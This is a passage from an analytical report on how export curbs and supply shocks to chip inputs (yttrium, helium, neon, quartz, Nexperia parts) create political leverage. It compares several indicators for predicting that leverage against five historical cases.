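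China has restricted only some mineral exports to Japan. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), a Bloomberg report from June, found that China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium so far that year and almost none of some forms of tungsten, while shipments of light rare earths were more or less normal. China has also continued to export finished magnets to Japan, sending about 212 tonnes in August, 17 percent less than a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). The stalled items are mainly those important to the defence industry, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

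Of these inputs, yttrium matters most for AI chips. Etching tools carve wafers with plasma, which also erodes the inside of the tool. Particles that break off can land on the wafer and ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium oxide or similar compounds. China exported 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2025, but only 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026.

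At the Chinese price of about $9 a kilogram, the 2025 shipments were worth around $11 million a year. Worldwide chip-related trade in 2022 was about 100,000 times as large, at about $1.2 trillion by Hillrichs and Wölfl's calculation.

China's yttrium oxide exports worldwide fell by only 26 percent, to 934 tonnes, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%*, 2026). This implies that exports to countries other than Japan more than doubled, from about 375 to 916 tonnes. Some of that material may have reached Japan indirectly, since Japanese buyers turned to South Korea and the United States. Even so, Japan's total imports fell by about 70 percent, to 294 tonnes. By a rough calculation from these figures, other countries replaced only about a fifth of what Japan lost from China.

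Prices outside China have soared. The European price was about 125 times the Chinese one in November, according to 王. High-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America, or 185 times the Chinese price, according to figures from the investment firm Sprott in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Japan's average import price in September was 64 times that of a year earlier. A 64-fold price rise and a 70 percent fall in purchases imply a demand elasticity of about 0.3. The true figure is probably lower, because companies were also using up their stocks and could not always buy as much as they wanted.

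The shortage has not yet stopped Japanese chipmaking. Kioxia, which makes flash memory, said in the autumn that its output was unaffected, and so did IHI, which makes jet engine parts. The Financial Times reported in October that Japan's yttrium stocks would last only a few months, according to Наумова's *FT* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Japanese government denied that they were about to run out, according to 凤凰网's *日媒：中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026), but it keeps the size of its reserves secret. Smaller companies elsewhere have had less protection. Two North American coating firms told Reuters in February that they had paused some production.

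New sources of yttrium will not ease the shortage soon. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce it in Malaysia by 2028, and Solvay of France expects raw material from Brazil in the same year. An American company delivered a first batch from a demonstration plant in November. High prices alone do not attract much new capacity, because lenders know China could end the shortage before a new refinery opens. Sprott's analysts therefore favour long contracts with a guaranteed minimum price, like the one the Pentagon gave the American miner MP Materials for two other rare earths.

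Tungsten has been easier to replace. Chipmakers use it in wiring, and *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes tungsten-based materials as widely used in chip manufacturing. But Japan has a lot of tungsten scrap from worn-out cutting tools. Mitsubishi Materials already gets about 70 percent of its tungsten from recycling, which Japanese metal companies increased after China's rare-earth embargo in 2010.

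China has also hurt a few suppliers to its own chip industry. The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to buy Chinese yttrium, use it in Fukuoka to make protective coatings for chipmaking tools, and sell the coatings back to China. In August its president said it had too little yttrium to export any. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that since 8 September, Chinese importers have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to form thin films on wafers. Japan leads in the purest grades, so Chinese factories may have to pay more or accept a worse product.

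So far Takaichi has not retracted her remark. Some Japanese executives want talks with Beijing, but Tokyo's main response has been to ask Washington for help, and American officials have asked China to sell more to Japan. The Straits Times' report suggests that Beijing chose its targets partly to avoid provoking the United States. If so, Japan's alliance with the United States has limited how much pressure China is willing to apply.

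### Nexperia's cheap chips

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which sell for a few cents. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over the company's major decisions, saying it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. On 4 October China stopped exports from the company's plant in Dongguan, which handled about 70 percent of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

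Nexperia sold about $2 billion of chips in 2024. Some 60 percent of those sales were to the car industry, or roughly $14 for every car built worldwide. Competitors make similar parts, but carmakers and their suppliers have to test a new part before relying on it. That usually takes months, and many of them had only a few weeks of stock.

Honda suffered most visibly. It halted a plant in Mexico, cut output in the United States and Canada, and expected to lose production of about 110,000 cars. It estimated that this would reduce its annual operating profit by ¥150 billion ($1 billion). At the average of $14 a car, those cars would have needed about $1.5 million of Nexperia's chips, so Honda's estimated loss was more than 600 times the value of the missing chips.

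Beijing wanted the Dutch to withdraw their order and return control of Nexperia to Wingtech. In early November, after Trump and Xi had met, China began to exempt chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. But Wingtech did not regain control, and the court kept the chief executive out.

Nexperia's Dutch managers had meanwhile stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so each side was withholding something the other needed. The Chinese operation began looking for wafers elsewhere in late 2025 and has since rebuilt much of its supply chain, Yicai Global reports. The company remains split. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech for $2 billion, accusing it of building a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech denies the accusation (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A Dutch court has also granted Nexperia an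 injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

AI processors do not depend on Nexperia in particular, although servers and their power supplies contain similar simple parts. The case is relevant mainly because it shows how much damage a missing part can do even if it costs only a few cents.

### Neon, quartz and helium

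Wars and storms have also cut off chip inputs without anyone intending to coerce the buyers. These disruptions help show how much harm a physical shortage does, because the shortage does not depend on how strictly a government enforces a ban.

The lasers in DUV lithography machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Before 2022, two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the neon that the world's chipmakers used. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and both companies had stopped production by 11 March. Chipmakers used about 540 tonnes of neon a year, worth only about $40 million at the Chinese price of late 2021. The price had quadrupled by the time of the invasion and later rose to well over ten times its earlier level.

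Even AI processors depend on neon, because EUV machines print only their finest layers and DUV machines, whose lasers use neon, print the rest. Still, no major chip factory reported stopping for lack of it. Neon prices had jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so many chipmakers had already found additional suppliers and built up stocks. Laser makers had learned to use less gas, and Chinese and South Korean companies expanded their neon output within months.

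In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town that supplies most of the purest natural quartz. Both mining companies stopped work. Sibelco, the larger one, restarted in about two weeks, and The Quartz Corp followed later in October. Wafer makers and their crucible suppliers had months of stock, so the interruption was too short to affect chip production. It therefore doesn't show how long it would take to replace the quartz.

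The helium disruption has lasted much longer. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and flush out equipment. The war that began in February 2026 has cut off about 30 percent of the world's supply, and the gases that could replace helium for some uses cost far more, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck infrastructure in Qatar, one of the three largest producers, according to St. John's *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026). Liquid helium slowly boils off, so most buyers can keep only a few weeks' supply in ordinary containers.

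Taiwan looked especially exposed because it got nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that helium could hold back AI chips (Zafar 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). By July, the United States had become the main supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The switch took less than five months, and no major chipmaker appears to have closed a production line.

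Other producers made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). Neither country was demanding anything from its customers. The United States had sold its helium reserve in 2024 and did not add helium to its list of critical materials until October 2026.

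### Why most shortages stopped at alarm

The table compares the cases. Trade values are approximate, and "none reported" means that no major chipmaker announced a stoppage.

| Cut-off | Yearly trade affected | Supplier's share | Output lost | Concession | Bearing on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Japanese chemicals, 2019 | $350 million | 44–94% of South Korea's imports | None reported | None for over three years | Direct, through EUV photoresist |
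| Gallium and germanium, from 2023 | Under $100 million | 98% and 60% of world output | Little | None before the 2025 truce | Lasers and power parts in data centres |
| Rare-earth magnets, April 2025 | $3 billion | About 90% of world output | Car plants closed for one to two weeks | Design software and H20 sales resumed | Only through the concession |
| Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Mostly not in force | Over 90% of world refining | None | Blacklist rule suspended, tariff cut | Direct, but only threatened |
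| Nexperia, 2025 | $1.4 billion | 70% of the company's shipments | About 110,000 Honda cars | Dutch order suspended | Little |
| Yttrium oxide to Japan, 2026 | $11 million | About 90% of Japan's imports | None reported by chipmakers | None | Direct, through etching tools |
| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | $20 million | About 50% of world supply | None reported | No demand | Direct, through DUV lasers |
| Spruce Pine quartz, 2024 | Under $1 billion | 70–90% of world supply | None | No demand | Direct, through wafers |
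| Qatari helium, 2026 | Under $1 billion | About 30% of world supply | None reported | No demand | Direct, through fabrication |

Although chipmaking is a more delicate process than carmaking, chip factories came through these shortages better than car factories, partly because they held larger stocks. Chipmakers lose so much when a line stops that they keep months' worth of most chemicals that last that long, while carmakers have spent decades reducing their inventories. The quartz mines reopened and Japan granted its first photoresist licence before the chipmakers' stocks ran out.

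Chipmakers can also outbid other users, since these inputs are a small part of a chip's cost. Even at 125 times its usual price, an input that normally makes up 0.1 percent of the cost would raise the total by only about 12 percent. A small coating firm can't pay that much, so it runs out first. This is one reason a 30 percent fall in the world's helium supply has not led to a similar fall in chip output. Outbidding others helps less against an embargo on a single country, because its chipmakers may find no one willing to sell.

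Most of the cut-offs were incomplete. South Korea could get photoresist from Belgium, American buyers could get gallium through other countries, and Japan is still getting some yttrium. This can make a chokepoint look weaker than it would be under a ban enforced everywhere. None of the cases involved a complete and lasting embargo on an input like Ajinomoto's insulating film, so they don't rule out severe damage from one.

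### Where the concessions came from

The US and Dutch governments made concessions in 2025, but Japan's has not made any in 2026. Shortages of magnets and Nexperia chips closed car plants within weeks, which gave large employers a reason to press their governments for a deal. Japan's yttrium shortage has so far caused much less visible damage.

The demands also differed in how hard they were to meet. Washington could let software companies sell again, and a Dutch minister could suspend an order, without either government admitting it had been wrong. Beijing wants Takaichi to retract a public statement about Taiwan, which would damage her at home and make Japan look easy to intimidate. In 2019 Japan wanted Seoul to set aside the effect of a court ruling on a painful part of Korea's history. A threat large enough to reopen software sales may be far too small to win concessions like those.

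In 2025 China could also grant magnet licences in exchange for lower US tariffs, so it is hard to tell how much of each concession resulted from pressure over minerals and how much from ordinary bargaining. The record also overrepresents open disputes, because a government that gives in to a private threat has no reason to announce it.

Yttrium may be a better test in 2027. If China keeps the restrictions and Japan's stocks last only months, those stocks should run down well before Lynas and Solvay can supply much. A toolmaker that cannot coat its parts would probably have to delay deliveries first, and chip factories would lose output later, as their existing parts wore out.

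## Which measures predict leverage better

A measure of leverage is most useful before a cut-off, while the target can still build up stocks and the coercing state can still reconsider. A government could calculate several such measures today, but they require very different data, and each would have been wrong about at least one well-known case.

### Concentration

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman published a study of how states turn trade into political power. He argued that a country becomes dependent when it trades mostly with a few large partners, and he devised an index to measure this. The modern version, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is

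index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one supplier's share of the market, written as a fraction. (Hirschman took the square root of the sum, which later users dropped.) A single supplier gives an index of 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

The index needs only market shares, so it is easy to calculate for many inputs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated it for the inputs to AI and found about 10,000 for EUV machines, 9,804 for gallium, 8,100 for advanced packaging, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 2,030 for design software.

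The gallium figure is calculated by country, while the other four are calculated by firm. Concentration by country matters more for coercion, because a government can order all its firms to stop selling at once. South Korea makes about 80 percent of high-bandwidth memory and the United States nearly all the rest, so the index by country is about 6,800. For design software it is at least 5,500, since the three leading firms are all based in the United States and have 74 percent of the market. The gap between the firm and country figures can be much larger. For the most capable AI models, Akimitsu gives an index of about 500 by developer and about 5,500 by country.

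Even when calculated by country, the index doesn't measure how long a buyer would need to replace the supplier. Gallium and EUV machines score almost the same, though other countries could probably replace most of China's gallium within three years and nobody could replace ASML in ten. The index is useful for making a first list of inputs, but it ranks them poorly.

### Import dependence, net of the reply

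Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, add two things that Hirschman's index leaves out: how hard each good is to replace, and what the target could withhold in return. They first calculate how much country n depends on country i:

dependence of n on i = sum over all goods of (n's imports of the good from i ÷ n's total imports) ÷ θ

Here θ is the good's trade elasticity, which is the elasticity of substitution between different countries' versions of it, minus 1. A low θ means that buyers find it hard to switch, so those imports count for more. Then

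power of i over n = dependence of n on i − dependence of i on n

The calculation needs trade figures for each pair of countries, which are public, and elasticities, which Liu and Yang take from earlier research. (The power formula of Clayton and colleagues also needs each country's spending on home-made inputs.)

Liu and Yang tested whether this kind of power affects diplomacy. They used a database of contacts between governments reported in newspapers, such as requests for meetings, offers to mediate and appeals for cooperation, and compared each pair of countries with itself over time from 2001 to 2021. When the imbalance of power between two countries rose by one standard deviation, their contact the next year was 38.4 percent higher on average, or 18.8 percent higher at the median. The result held after they controlled for total trade and differences in GDP, and the effect was stronger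 for goods that are hard to replace.

That is good evidence that dependence leads governments to hold talks, but weaker evidence that the dependent side concedes, because Liu and Yang could not observe what would have happened without the talks. They also found that countries cut imports from partners with whom relations have worsened, so a low score may mean that a country has already protected itself.

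The main difficulty for chip inputs is that the measure still depends on import value. The three chemicals Japan restricted in 2019 made up about 0.07 percent of South Korea's imports. To count as much as $10 billion of ordinary goods with a trade elasticity of 5, those $350 million of chemicals would need an elasticity below 0.2.

The formula is also an approximation that works when the supplier has a small share of the market. Under the exact expression in Liu and Yang's model, with a trade elasticity of 0.78, losing a supplier with 20 percent of the market does about a fifth more damage than the approximation implies, and losing one with 95 percent does nearly five times as much. Most foreign shares are small, as Liu and Yang point out, but chokepoint suppliers have large ones.

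Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, avoid that approximation by simulating the cut-offs. In a model of 80 economies with 50 industries each, they cut all trade between two countries, let buyers and sellers replace part of it with other partners, and compare the damage as a share of each economy. They also checked 36 real sanctions from 1998 to 2022 and found that the country or group that started them was the stronger side in 32.

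That test shows which country starts a dispute but doesn't show which one wins. The model puts South Korea on the weaker side in 2019, yet Japan waited more than three years for a concession. Fifty industries are also far too coarse a breakdown to isolate lithography machines. On a trade-weighted scale from −1 to 1, the Netherlands scores −0.19 and Taiwan −0.50, despite being home to ASML and TSMC.

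### Product lists and types of chokepoint

The European Commission looks at individual products instead of whole countries. Three of its economists, Arjona, Connell Garcia and Herghelegiu, in *The EU's strategic dependencies unveiled*, explain how it screens about 5,400 imported products. A product counts as a dependency if it meets all of these conditions:

- Fewer than three foreign countries supply most of the EU's imports from outside the bloc.
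- Imports from outside the EU make up at least half of all imports, including those from other member states.
- Imports from outside the EU exceed the EU's total exports of the product.

The economists then rank the products on all three indicators together, keep the top tenth and pick out those in sensitive industries. This leaves 204 products, which account for 9.2 percent of the value of imports from outside the EU. A 2021 version of the method found 137 products (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The economists also test for products that one country supplies to much of the world. Nearly a fifth of the 204 fall into the riskiest tenth on that test.

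The Commission's method assesses products regardless of their value, so it can identify cheap inputs. Arjona and colleagues give the example of face masks, which cost little before the pandemic and caused serious trouble when they ran short. But the method uses exports as a rough sign of whether the EU could make the product itself, and Mejean and Rousseaux argue that it should also consider actual production capacity. The method also doesn't distinguish friendly suppliers from hostile ones, which the Carnegie Endowment tries to correct by adding a measure of political affinity.

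None of these indicators explains why a product is hard to replace. In the 2025 conference paper *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, the political scientist Mertens proposes judging each product by market power and the cost of substitution. Mertens points out that the same firm may sell one product that customers cannot do without and another they could easily buy elsewhere. Nittobo's T-glass and its more ordinary glass are probably an example.

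Mertens names four sources of chokepoints. The examples and the likely ways out in the table are original suggestions.

| Source of the chokepoint | Possible example | How a target might escape |
|---|---|---|
| International network effects | Dollar payments, or the software that developers write for Nvidia's processors | Many users move to another system together |
| Technological advantage | EUV machines | Years of research and trials in factories |
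| Localised raw material | Spruce Pine quartz | Other deposits or a synthetic version |
| Single buyer (monopsony) | None in AI chips; China's purchases of chip tools come closest | The seller finds other customers |

Knowing the source of a chokepoint helps in judging how long it will last, which market share cannot show. But gallium, which China dominates through low costs, fits none of the four types well and would probably need a fifth.

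### Time to replace, less stocks

The most direct measure compares how long a target needs to replace an input with how much of it the target has stored. If replacement takes T months, the target needs T months' worth of the input to keep going. Its stocks provide S months' worth. If the cut-off stops only a fraction w of normal supply, the rest keeps arriving, so

months of output lost = w × T − S

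or zero if the result is negative. This assumes that the factory cannot run at all without the input and that it receives no help from other suppliers until the replacement is ready.

Suppose a Korean chipmaker in 2019 had a two-month stock of photoresist and needed two years to replace its Japanese suppliers. Under a complete ban, it would have lost 22 months of output. If Japan had held back only 8 percent of normal supply, the stock would have covered the shortfall for the full two years. Whether a factory stops can therefore depend on small changes in how strictly a government enforces its controls.

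The same arithmetic can give a rough idea of stocks that a government keeps secret. Japan's imports of yttrium oxide fell by about 70 percent in the first nine months of 2026. If Japanese companies kept using it at the normal rate, they must have started with more than six months' supply (0.7 × 9 = 6.3). But they may have cut their use, so this is only a rough estimate.

For machines, one would instead count how far the target falls short of its planned number each year until a replacement is available.

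This measure comes closest to the definition of leverage, but its data are the hardest to get. Companies rarely publish how much stock they hold. Only engineers who have tried to qualify a second source can give a good estimate of T, and even they may not know how much faster they could work in an emergency. The value of w depends on a political decision that nobody has yet made.

### What trade codes miss

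Customs offices classify goods by the Harmonized System, whose most detailed worldwide codes have six digits. Hillrichs and Wölfl identified 72 such codes for semiconductors, 27 for chips, 29 for equipment and 16 for materials. The codes don't distinguish an AI processor from an ordinary one, or a new model of machine from an old one, so export shares tend to understate concentration. If ten countries were each the sole maker of one of ten equally valuable tools, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 10,000 for each tool, but only 1,000 for a single code covering all ten.

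Trade figures also don't show suppliers further up the chain. Ajinomoto's insulating film leaves Japan, becomes part of a substrate elsewhere, and reaches an American data centre inside a processor that American import figures record as a Taiwanese chip. Servicing equipment may leave no customs record unless a spare part crosses a border.

A successful embargo makes trade data even more misleading. China has never received an EUV machine, so any measure that uses actual imports will record its dependence on them as zero, even though they are the tightest chokepoint in the industry.

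Data on individual suppliers could fill some of these gaps. If analysts knew which firms supply each input to each factory, they could remove every supplier that a given government can command and see which factories have no approved source left. Some supplier data is already available. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026) starts from 3,450 listed companies with links to semiconductors and uses 27,926 supplier–customer relationships, along with trade data for only 25 product codes. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) uses language models to map the industry's firms.

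Such data are still far from complete. ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers, a number equal to almost a fifth of all the relationships in the first dataset. Listed companies disclose more than private ones, so a firm like Huawei is harder to trace. A recorded link between two firms also does not show whether the customer has approved another supplier. Companies know this about their own inputs. *De-risky business*, from the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, recommends that governments work more closely with companies while protecting commercial secrets.

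### Five cases

The table shows whether each measure, calculated beforehand, would have roughly predicted what happened. The ratings are this report's own judgements, and several are debatable. For China's minerals, the case is the 2025 restriction on rare-earth magnets.

| Case | What happened | Value-added share | Concentration index, by country | Liu and Yang's measure | Commission's test | Time to replace, less stocks |
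|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV machines and China | Large, lasting loss | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Japan and South Korea, 2019 | Alarm, no reported loss of output | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| China's rare-earth magnets, 2025 | Car plants closed, concessions followed | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Car output lost, Dutch order suspended | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
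| US controls on AI chips | Large loss, with growing Chinese substitution | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

**ASML and China.** Europe has 11 percent of the industry's value added and China has 6 percent, but these shares don't show that a European firm could hold China back for years. The concentration index does show ASML's leverage, because it is at its maximum when there is only one supplier of EUV machines. Liu and Yang's measure wrongly gives China the advantage, since China supplies a far larger share of Dutch imports than the Netherlands supplies of China's. The Commission's test cannot flag EUV machines because China doesn't import them. Time to replace is ten years or more, and China has no EUV machines from ASML to use in the meantime.

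**Japan and South Korea.** Value-added shares of 14 percent for Japan and 16 percent for South Korea suggest an even match, and neither country did much damage. This agreement looks like luck, because the shares contain almost no information about photoresist. Japan supplied over 90 percent of South Korea's imports of two of the chemicals, so the concentration index would have been above 8,100 and the Commission's test would probably have flagged both, but these would have been false alarms. Liu and Yang's measure gets a "partly" because it implies a modest Japanese advantage. About 10 percent of South Korea's imports came from Japan, while about 4 percent of Japan's came from South Korea. Time to replace, less stocks, predicts a severe shortage only under a full ban, and anyone using it in July 2019 would have had to guess that Japan would keep granting licences, as it did.

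Value-added tables for chips leave out rare-earth magnets. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of 8,100 for rare-earth processing. The Commission's economists had put permanent magnets on their list using data from 2017 to 2020, years before the shortage. This is the best genuine forecast in the table. Carmakers had a few weeks of stock and would have needed years to replace China's refineries and magnet plants. Liu and Yang's finding that China had the advantage over the United States in trade from 2001 to 2020 fits the result, but magnets contributed hardly anything to that score.

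In the Nexperia case, neither the European nor the Chinese share of value added would have drawn attention to diodes that cost a few cents. Many countries make similar parts, so the concentration index would have been low and the Commission's test would probably not have flagged them. Liu and Yang's measure correctly rates China as stronger than the Netherlands, but it reflects the two countries' overall trade rather than these parts. It was more useful to know that carmakers had a few weeks of stock and needed months to approve another part.

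**AI chips.** The American share of value added, 38 percent against China's 6, suggests that Washington could do serious harm, and it has. But the shares would be the same for simple chips, where Washington has much less leverage. One American firm sells 86 percent of AI processors, according to Akimitsu, so the concentration index is at least 7,400. By Liu and Yang's measure, the United States has little power over China. The Commission's test would not easily separate AI processors from other chips, and it would point to Taiwan rather than the United States because most of the processors are made there. Chinese firms had some Nvidia chips in stock, but they needed years to find substitutes for new ones and still haven't matched the best.

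### How much five cases can prove

Time to replace, minus stocks, predicts four cases correctly, the concentration index predicts three, and value-added share predicts two. Changing a single case could alter this ranking. If gallium replaced magnets as the mineral case, time to replace and value-added share would tie at three. Value-added share would gain a case because it would have correctly predicted little damage, and time to replace would lose one because it would have predicted a shortage in the United States, which kept getting Chinese gallium through other countries.

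Chance could also produce a score like this. A measure that gave a random yes or no in each case would get at least four out of five right about 19 percent of the time. With five such measures, at least one would score that well about 65 percent of the time.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. Many estimates of replacement time come from people who already know what happened, and anyone who knows that Honda's plants stopped will naturally look up Honda's inventories. The concentration index and the Commission's list are less exposed to this bias because other people produced them for other purposes.

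The cases are also a biased sample, because threats that succeed often stay private. In Liu and Yang's model, governments always reach a deal and no sanction ever takes effect. Real governments make mistakes, so some threats do end in sanctions, probably when the target was unusually determined or one side misjudged the other. Clayton and colleagues' text-reading method can find some successful threats, but not those that a minister makes in private.

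### Five questions about one input

No single number measures everything that mattered in these cases, so it makes sense to ask a few questions about each input. The table applies them to a hypothetical Japanese ban on selling Ajinomoto's insulating film to China.

| Question | Answer for the film | Data that would test the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Need: does production stop without it? | Probably, for most advanced processors | Dismantled Chinese processors, and trials with other films |
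| Supplier share: how much of the supply can the state withhold? | About 99 percent of the film comes from Japan | Shipments by maker and destination |
| Time to replace against stocks: how long is the gap? | Two to three years to replace; stocks unknown | Substrate makers' inventories and their records of testing Chinese films |
| Authority: will the suppliers obey? | Yes for film made in Japan; less certain for substrates made in Taiwan | Export law, resale contracts and Taiwan's position |
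| Retaliation: what can the target do in return? | A great deal, since China already restricts minerals that Japan needs | Japan's stocks of those minerals and its other sources |

This example uses invented numbers to show how the answers combine. Suppose that Chinese firms would lose $1 billion of output a month without the film, have a four-month stock of it and need 30 months to replace their Japanese suppliers. If they can still get 40 percent of the film they need already built into substrates from Taiwan, they lose the equivalent of 14 months of output (0.6 × 30 − 4), or $14 billion. If Japan's suppliers lose $0.2 billion in sales and Chinese retaliation costs Japan another $12 billion, Japan's net leverage is only $1.8 billion.

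If Taiwan's substrate makers joined the ban and only 5 percent of supply got through, China's loss would rise to $24.5 billion. Japan's net leverage would rise nearly sevenfold, to about $12 billion. In this example, persuading Taiwan matters far more than the price of the film, which has little effect on the result.

Tokyo would then have to decide whether to press the substrate makers or their government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares the two approaches. Firms can be easier to coerce because each ignores how its compliance makes the alternative less attractive to the others. A government takes that effect into account, but it can also change the behaviour of firms that the coercing state cannot threaten directly. Approaching the government looks more promising here because there are only a few large substrate makers and the Taiwanese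 government has its own reasons to restrict sales to China.

A proper test would start with written answers to these questions for several dozen inputs, including some that nobody expects to matter. When a ban, storm or war next interrupts the supply of one of them, researchers could compare the predicted loss with the actual one. Accidents would be especially useful because they happen whether or not a target has refused a demand. If a Chinese substrate maker used a domestic film in large volumes of AI processors within a year, that would count heavily against the estimate above for the film.
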